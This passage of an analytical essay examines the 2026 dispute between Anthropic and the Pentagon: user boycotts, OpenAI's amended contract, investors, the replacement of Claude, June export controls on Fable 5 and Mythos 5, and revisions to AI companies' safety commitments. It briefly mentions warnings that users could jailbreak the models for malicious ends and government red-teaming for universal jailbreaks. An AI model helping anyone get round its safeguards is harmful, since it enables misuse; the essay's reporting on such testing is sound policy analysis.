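These figures show that users reacted, but less than the headlines suggested. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on Saturday, but after the weekend's losses they were only 2 per cent below their level of 23 February. Some of Saturday's drop may reflect lower weekend use. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's, and its worldwide daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday.

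Claude was already rising in the App Store rankings before the dispute peaked. It was 124th on 28 January and a little over 20 places from the top by 22 February, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. The top places are the hardest to gain, so the refusal probably helped. A new feature that let people import their saved information from other chatbots may also have helped.

Lee's data end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they show four days of heavy losses but not whether the boycott lasted. They also exclude cancelled subscriptions, which would have cost OpenAI more than losing free users. But OpenAI's leaders had to decide what to do that weekend, without knowing when the losses would stop.

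### Whether the backlash caused OpenAI's amendment

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new contract language that restricts surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data. Many people concluded that the backlash had forced the change. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI had also made the deal in great haste and may have needed to revise it anyway.

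According to a New York Times account in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, Altman contacted Emil Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, and they had a framework within 24 hours. Altman told all staff about the talks late on Thursday (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On Friday afternoon he told a staff meeting that the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines into the contract (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He announced the agreement a few hours later.

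OpenAI spent the weekend defending its Pentagon deal. In a public question-and-answer session on X, Sam Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". Asked about purchased data, Katrina Mulligan replied, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." She added that the contract already prohibited mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). By Monday evening, the company had a clause on purchased data.

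OpenAI officially said it added the language "to make our principles as clear as possible". Altman came closer to crediting the critics. He wrote on X that "there was so much focus on this" that the company wanted to be especially clear, including about commercially acquired information. Axios reported that Altman, not the Pentagon, asked to rework the contract. He told employees about the change before he told the public, and announced it before anyone had formally signed it. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to pressure, since it could have waited for the signatures if it only wanted to clarify the contract.

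OpenAI may have amended the contract because the first version was unfinished, rather than in response to pressure. Two days is very little time to write a contract for classified work, and Altman had told staff on Friday that the red lines would be in it, so the lawyers might have returned to the surveillance clause anyway. But OpenAI did not describe the February text as provisional. It published the clauses on Saturday as proof that its safeguards were better than Anthropic's, and it would have had good reason to wait if it expected to rewrite them within two days.

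The Decoder says leaks were the likely cause of the amendment, because they showed OpenAI pursuing the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. But the leaks surely made the criticism worse, so they were part of the backlash rather than a separate cause. They also don't explain why the amendment covered surveillance, since Altman could have apologised for looking "opportunistic and sloppy" without changing the surveillance terms.

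The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree to the amendment. It needed a replacement for Claude while US forces were fighting in Iran, and the amendment helped it in its argument with Anthropic. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". These reasons help to explain why the Pentagon gave OpenAI a promise that it had refused Anthropic, but not why OpenAI asked for one.

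Most likely, the backlash made OpenAI reopen the contract when it did, and critics' specific objection to purchased data determined what it asked for. Without the criticism, some clarification might still have come later, perhaps with weaker wording. Only the messages Altman and Michael exchanged that weekend could settle the matter, and neither side has released them.

The effect of staff is harder to separate from that of customers, because both were protesting on the same days. Altman spoke of "extremely difficult brand consequences" at the meeting on 3 March, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman defends Pentagon deal internally, calls backlash 'really painful'* (2026). This suggests that he was thinking about the public as well as his employees. In a roughly comparable case, Google's staff protested in April, but few customers seem to have noticed. Google's deal lacks even OpenAI's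 contractual guarantee on surveillance, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Public attention may therefore have been decisive at OpenAI. However, the Pentagon needed a new supplier much less by late April, so Google might have got worse terms even with a boycott.

The backlash also had a clear limit, since critics had objected to the weapons clause too and OpenAI left it alone.

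### Investors

Investors can refuse to put in more money, sell their shares or press management in private. Withholding money was a weak threat against Anthropic in early 2026. That February it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and 32 other investors joined those who led the round, according to Axios' *Pro Rata*.

One venture capital firm, 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., did abandon an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 17 February, a week before Hegseth's ultimatum, so it was not a response to Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic had been seeking allies close to the president. It had recently appointed a former deputy chief of staff to Trump to its board and had explored taking money from the fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic lost a possible connection to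 the White House, but the investment was worth only a few per cent of what the company had just raised.

Existing investors had more to lose. By early March more than 200 of them had put over $60 billion into Anthropic, and many expected to sell shares to the public soon. If contractors had obeyed Hegseth's order of 27 February literally, Nvidia would have had to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to run its models. Investors therefore had a financial reason to want that threat removed, whatever they thought about surveillance.

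Anthropic's investors disagreed about its dispute with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six investors. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's two limits but disliked national security matters being discussed in public, and warned that America's adversaries accept far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a "net positive", with "millions of supporters won", and thought the company had done the right thing even if that prediction proved wrong. Several early investors have ties to effective altruism and had invested in a company that advertised its caution, so they had less reason to be surprised.

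The largest shareholders have more influence than these six. They include Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. He also met Amodei. Two other large backers, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted fellow investors to look for a solution. Anthropic still kept both limits and sued on 9 March.

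Anthropic's later growth is weak evidence that it could afford the refusal. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing in November. But the company was already growing at a similar pace before the break, with annualised revenue in February more than ten times that of a year before. The refusal may have won customers, lost them or both, and total revenue does not separate these effects from demand for better models. Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked the widest measures within a month, so investors never found out how much Hegseth's full ban would have cost them.

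## How the Pentagon replaced Claude and how relations with government changed

Refusing a customer's terms gives a supplier bargaining power only if the customer has no alternative. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the Pentagon already had a second supplier under contract, xAI, which had accepted "all lawful use" of Grok. A defence official had confirmed the day before that xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

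Officials still admitted that getting rid of Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do all of Claude's work. The Pentagon therefore also sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI. One source said the Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal". They reached a deal four days later.

### OpenAI's agreement

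Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon late on Friday 27 February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Hegseth had ordered Anthropic's designation a few hours earlier. OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It also said it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

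The agreement with OpenAI probably made a settlement with Anthropic less likely. Grok would otherwise have been the Pentagon's only option for classified work if it broke with Anthropic. Officials could also now point to a company that had signed despite declaring the same red lines as Anthropic. But the Pentagon still had to install OpenAI's models, and US forces were using Claude in Iran that weekend, which may be why Michael kept sending Amodei drafts until 4 March.

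The deal also worsened the rivalry between the two companies. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 5 March Amodei apologised for his leaked memo, which had also suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise".

### Google and the agreements of 1 May

Google signed a contract for classified work in late April. It also allows any lawful use, but Google gave up more control than OpenAI did. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, whereas Axios, citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract states that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Alex Turner, the DeepMind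 researcher who had tried to stop the deal, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Google had nevertheless turned down other military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey voice commands. OpenAI took part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets, according to Axios. An all-lawful-uses clause governs what the Pentagon may do with a model it already has, so a company that signs one can still decline to build a particular weapon. But military engineers may be able to do similar work themselves with the general model on their network.

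On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department said the companies would put their technology on networks at impact levels 6 and 7, "for lawful operational use". Level 7 covers top-secret work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate there.

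The Pentagon had fewer replacements for Claude than the figure of eight suggests. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing, and the Miami Herald judged their agreements less important than those with the model makers, which determine how the Pentagon can use AI in war. Nvidia is best known for chips. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) pointed out that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. The established rivals to Claude were still ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

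Little is known about the other companies' terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI and xAI, and Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts were identical, and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. OpenAI appears to have received such an offer, since its contract includes a clause on purchased data.

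Michael said the agreements came from a lesson about dependence. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," he told CNBC. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". The two motives are compatible, and avoiding reliance on one company would have been sound even without a dispute. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, called the expansion "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several models learn sooner that these systems differ and make mistakes. She also wanted the Pentagon to train users against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily.

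### Taking Claude out

The Pentagon's 180-day order to remove Claude ran until the start of September, but the work began slowly. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April. In early June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

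The move off Claude was unfinished when the deadline passed. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago".

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements. The comparison may also have been unfair, since the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude while removing it.

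Another official at the same conference told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence that Claude is the better model, because the official was complaining about the unclassified GenAI.mil and blamed its missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use AI inside an email inbox.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's report, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude was built into so many systems. That would put the end of the process in late October, more than three weeks after the BBC's report. The two-month figure may be a loose estimate. If not, some offices were still using Claude when the Pentagon said that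 use had ended.

### How much bargaining power Anthropic had

If use did end by 5 October, removing Claude took a little over seven months from Trump's ban, about five weeks longer than the Pentagon had allowed. That overrun is modest for software embedded in many classified systems.

The military stopped relying on Claude for its most urgent work sooner. Stanley's estimate implies the switch in Iran could not begin before the second half of April, and Michael's "months ago" suggests Maven had switched by about July. The Pentagon therefore probably depended on Claude in combat for two to five months after the break.

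The Pentagon could not replace Claude for several months of the war, which would normally give a supplier a lot of leverage, but Anthropic could have used it only by threatening to withdraw the model. Amodei had promised to keep supplying Claude, and the company could not switch off the copies on military networks. The Pentagon never had to fight without a model. Threatening to withdraw Claude would also have confirmed Michael's fears and given Hegseth a better argument for invoking the Defense Production Act.

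Anthropic could realistically withhold only new versions and technical help. These matter more as the installed model ages, but by then competitors have had time to install their own. This leverage may have kept Michael negotiating and helped Anthropic win changes to some of the wording, but Anthropic did not get the promise on Americans' data.

Keeping quiet about a transition would have left the Pentagon worried and arguably preserved Anthropic's strongest leverage. It would also have put soldiers at risk over a contract dispute and made it hard for Anthropic to present itself afterwards as a responsible supplier.

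### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

Anthropic regained some influence in April with Mythos Preview, a new model that is strong at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences first. Some federal agencies also wanted access. By mid-April the White House was discussing how to use Mythos across the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

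The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was apparently already using Mythos Preview, according to two sources who spoke to Axios. They also said the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued in court that those tools endangered national security (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2026). If the report is right, the NSA's need for cyber defence outweighed the designation. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's October statement covered the NSA.

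Civilian agencies were free to return to Claude after Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban on 26 March. In September Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that Fable 5.1, then its latest model, was available on the company's government platform and that more products would follow (FedScoop, 2026). Her statement shows that agencies could buy Claude, but not how many did. Some may have stayed away to avoid trouble with the White House.

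By then the administration was openly divided. In early September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company was "back on the right side". Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that Michael posted a reply the next day, saying Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry.

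### The export controls of June

Anthropic had a second serious clash with the government, this time with the Commerce Department, between the April talks and Lutnick's praise. On 9 June Anthropic released two related models, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

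There is better evidence that security concerns prompted the order than that it was retaliation against Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get round their safeguards, for malicious purposes. Amazon, as a large investor in Anthropic, had no obvious wish to see it punished. Officials were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with links to China. Brown (2026) wrote in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that the order "sure looks like payback" for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, a reasonable suspicion given how the government had behaved in February.

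The way the order ended also counts against the payback theory. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had kept its two limits on military use, so if officials had imposed the order to punish those limits, they lifted it without getting a concession on them.

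OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon, is a useful comparison. On the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had requested this limit. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order. It may have brought the order on itself, since Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bad feeling from the winter could have made Amodei less willing to agree and officials quicker to issue an order. It probably influenced the government's methods more than its decision to act.

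Personal relations seem to have mattered in the dispute. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, led the June talks while Amodei stayed out of them, which people close to the discussions said reduced friction, according to The Next Web (2026). Brown then took on a larger role in the company's dealings with the White House.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is easier to separate from the Pentagon dispute, because a grudge over military contracts would not explain why the commission also investigated OpenAI, the Pentagon's new supplier. CBS News reported in October that the commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents.

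### Model testing and cyber defence

Anthropic and the government kept testing models together throughout the dispute. Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside organisations spend thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards, according to Quartz. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The US government helped test the models and then restricted them days later, which suggests either that its testers and decision-makers were badly coordinated or that the companies' warnings contained something new.

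The June settlement extended this work. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised more testing before release, more information sharing and joint research with the government. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Bove adds that Anthropic would set up research teams dedicated to the government's priorities.

These are substantial concessions from a company that had refused the Pentagon, but the government was asking for something different. In February it wanted to decide how it could use Claude, while in June it wanted a say in who else could use Claude and how well Anthropic protected it. Anthropic could agree to the June requests without weakening its red lines, and supporting government tests of powerful models fits its stated purpose.

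President Trump's order of 2 June had set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful models, but officials were still deciding case by case, without fixed rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed them to write the process down, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Days after the order, officials also reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations.

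### Allied governments

There is more evidence of Anthropic courting allied governments than of the reverse. Carlson said in September that the company wanted the "five eye community", the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, to have all its tools. According to Anthropic, the Canadian province of Alberta used Claude to find and fix security flaws in government systems. The company also opened an office in Seoul and announced Korean partnerships, though these may not involve the South Korean government. None of this was military work, and Anthropic might have sought the same customers even without the dispute in Washington.

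The June order made Anthropic a less dependable supplier for allies, because an American official could cut off their access overnight. Semafor reported that European and other allied officials were frustrated by this dependence on Washington. The same risk would apply to any American company, so the episode gave allies a reason to want alternatives to American models. Anthropic's willingness to refuse the Pentagon would not have helped them, because the Commerce Department's order left the company no choice about foreign users.

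### What the signatories gained

The companies that signed gained access to classified work that had gone mainly to Anthropic. OpenAI's and xAI's models took over on Maven, and the military's use of OpenAI's tools was growing by October, according to 정. Google announced its deal with pride, calling itself part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

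Signing with the Pentagon did not protect companies from other parts of the government, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 and the Federal Trade Commission. But it did spare them the kind of designation that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Each signatory also has less bargaining power than Anthropic had. OpenAI negotiated when the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement, and got better terms than Google did two months later, though Google may have cared less about them. Michael told reporters in September that the leading model changes "every month", and the department says it is building its systems to avoid being locked in to one supplier. When another company refuses a contract term, the Pentagon may already have a competitor's model running on the same network.

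## What changed in the companies' written safety commitments

AI companies publish two kinds of safety commitment. Some, such as usage policies and red lines, limit customers' use of a model. Others set conditions for the company's own training or release of a dangerous model. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about limits on use, but on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also loosened its main commitment about development. Some commentators connected the two events.

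A defence dispute is a likely cause of a change in a company's safety commitments if the change came after the pressure began, gave the other side something it wanted, and cannot be explained equally well by competition, revenue or the absence of regulation. By that test, the 2026 dispute is a likely cause of only one of the five main changes since 2024.

| Date | Document | Before | After | Did a defence dispute cause it? |
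|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI's usage policy | No "military and warfare" uses | No use to "develop or use weapons" | No known dispute |
| June 2024 | Anthropic's exceptions for government | General policy applied | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | No, though government customers' needs did |
| February 2025 | Google's AI principles | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law | No known dispute at the time |
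| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic "cannot commit" to the strictest safeguards alone | Probably not |
| 28 February and 2 March 2026 | OpenAI's red lines for military work | General usage policy | Three red lines, then a contract clause on surveillance | Yes, in large part |

### Limits on use before 2026

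Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. The version published that day told users not to harm themselves or others, gave developing or using weapons as an example, and did not mention the military. OpenAI told The Intercept, which reported the change, that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. That explains why the list became shorter, but not why OpenAI kept the ban on weapons and dropped the one on military use. Days later OpenAI gave a more convincing reason. It said some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording made it harder to work with customers OpenAI wanted. Its internal discussions from 2023 might show whether it wanted them mainly for the revenue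 or for the mission.

In June 2024, Anthropic instead kept its general policy and announced contractual exceptions for selected government agencies. These allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or to warn of possible military action. The bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations remained, although the terms for Pentagon work later allowed offensive cyber operations.

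Competition is a weak explanation for these exceptions, because Anthropic did not extend them to its other customers. The agencies' needs are the most likely cause. In the talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic also offered to give up most of its remaining restrictions on military use. If Pentagon pressure loosened any of Anthropic's commitments, it loosened these, in private and before the ultimatum.

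On 4 February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Its AI principles no longer list applications it will not pursue. Instead, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security.

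Commercial rivalry fits the timing at least as well. Since November 2024, Meta had opened its Llama models to defence contractors, Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, and OpenAI had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril. President Trump had also just revoked Biden's order on AI, which made it less likely that regulation would hold Google's competitors to similar limits. If revenue was decisive, Google's internal papers should contain estimates of the contracts it was losing because of the pledge, but no such papers are public.

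The withdrawal let Google sign its classified agreement of April 2026 without changing its principles again. Google could still turn down weapons work, as it did with the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, but its staff and critics no longer had a published rule to hold it to.

### Anthropic's promise about dangerous models

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In the last version before the dispute, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

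The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone with a basic technical education make a biological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic tested a model and could not show that it was safely below this threshold, the company had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3. If it had neither those protections nor an equally good stopgap, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete it. It also had to pause training any model of comparable or greater ability until the security protections were ready.

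Higher thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic expected such models to need protection against theft by governments, but had not yet worked out the details.

Under a footnote in the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated October 2024, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic widened the clause more than a year before the dispute with the Pentagon.

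### What the February revision removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What Anthropic recommends for all developers differs most clearly from what it promises to do itself in the case of a model that could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing it would help such a team significantly. That would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon,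 and share policy recommendations with officials.

Anthropic removed the general promise to pause, the predefined safety levels for future models and, as Williams and Freund note, the sections on radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not explain why it removed the weapons sections. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these weapons are unlikely to cause harm on the scale the policy is meant to address.

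Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and it added several duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including internal ones that pose significant extra risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to match it.

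Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models had contained the catastrophic risks. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met, so these promises may rarely take effect.

### Whether the Pentagon caused the revision

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the revision to the Pentagon's "pressure campaign" and noted that Anthropic "chose the same day" to drop its central pledge. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reported that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the change was unrelated to the negotiations.

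The history of the revision supports Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), posted the day the revision was published, that he first pushed for the change in February 2025. That was months before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept an all-lawful-uses clause. He has an interest in defending his work, but many colleagues would know if the date were wrong.

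The Roadmap that came with the new policy also predates the ultimatum. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists 19 February as the date the company set one of its goals, a better way of testing its own safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Axios had reported on 15 February that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off. But Anthropic could hardly have written a 19-page policy, a roadmap and a first Risk Report in the nine days after that report.

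The revision also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its usage policy for military work, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not set the limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. He did not soften his demand after the revision. A pause in training could have mattered indirectly by delaying the newest models, which Hegseth wanted quickly, but there is no public evidence that any official raised this with Anthropic.

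The Pentagon could still have influenced when Anthropic published. The company might have hoped that news of the ultimatum would draw attention away from the revision, or it might have kept to a date it had already set. Internal emails about the release date would settle this. If Anthropic wanted to avoid notice, the timing was a mistake, because publishing so close to the ultimatum made the change look like a surrender.

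Competition is a stronger explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). OpenAI had responded to the same problem in April 2025 by stating in its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

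In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", tests too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and future requirements that no company could meet alone. For example, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws.

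The flaw Karnofsky described may explain why Anthropic acted in early 2026. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down or stop, which "could be extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were below the line, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years.

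Anthropic's models were even closer to a lower threshold, which applied to a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote in the policy's update log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could double the pace of AI progress.

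It is hard to tell whether Anthropic acted for the reasons it gave or to protect its revenue. A company worried about careless competitors and a company worried about its sales would both keep their existing protections and drop expensive future ones. They would behave differently if restraint became less of a competitive disadvantage, for example because every leading competitor had adopted strong safeguards. Anthropic's stated reasoning would then require it to match those safeguards, even if that meant a delay, whereas a company that cared mainly about revenue would look for reasons to doubt its competitors' evidence.

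Anthropic most likely changed its written safety commitments because expensive requirements were approaching and it did not expect its rivals or the government to share the burden. At most, the Pentagon affected when the change was announced.

### Why Anthropic kept its use limits

Anthropic refused to give up two limits on use in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. This was partly because the limits were easier to keep, since the company only had to decline a contract term. To keep the promise, it would have had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, using tests it no longer trusted for that purpose, and then perhaps stop training for years.

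Commercial risk explains less than one might expect, because Anthropic faced it in both cases. A long pause could have lost the company its place among the leading AI companies, and the refusal exposed it to the designation that Hegseth had threatened.

Anthropic's own explanation in version 3.0 was that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", so a pause might make the world less safe. By contrast, the company could turn down two military uses and continue its research and other sales.

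The same argument could, however, justify giving up the use limits. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic's refusal may have done little to reduce overall surveillance or the total number of autonomous weapons. Anthropic seems to have judged a pause by its effect on total risk, but military uses by what it was willing to let its own product do. Someone may reasonably refuse to take part in a wrong that others will commit anyway, but that principle could also support refusing to build a dangerous model that others will build anyway. The announcement of the new policy does not address this.

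Critics saw the revision as part of a longer retreat. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "slowly unraveling" its commitment to safety. Gizmodo suggested that, on a less charitable reading, the company knew the public could not enforce its standards and saw no reason to restrain itself. Williams and Freund were alarmed at first. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They also pointed out that a pause would have warned governments more convincingly than a report.

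They ended up more favourable, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Karnofsky likewise argued that people work harder towards a goal they can reach, and compared this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

The company's argument for changing the policy is fairly good, but its critics are right about trust. Karnofsky conceded that the old policy easily gave the impression of binding Anthropic to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Anyone who relied on that impression now has reason to be cautious about Anthropic's other voluntary commitments, including its red lines. But Anthropic kept the red lines when the government threatened to punish it, whereas the promise to pause never faced a comparable test before the company withdrew it.

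### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. On 2 April it added that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. On 29 April it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. The trust can now request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

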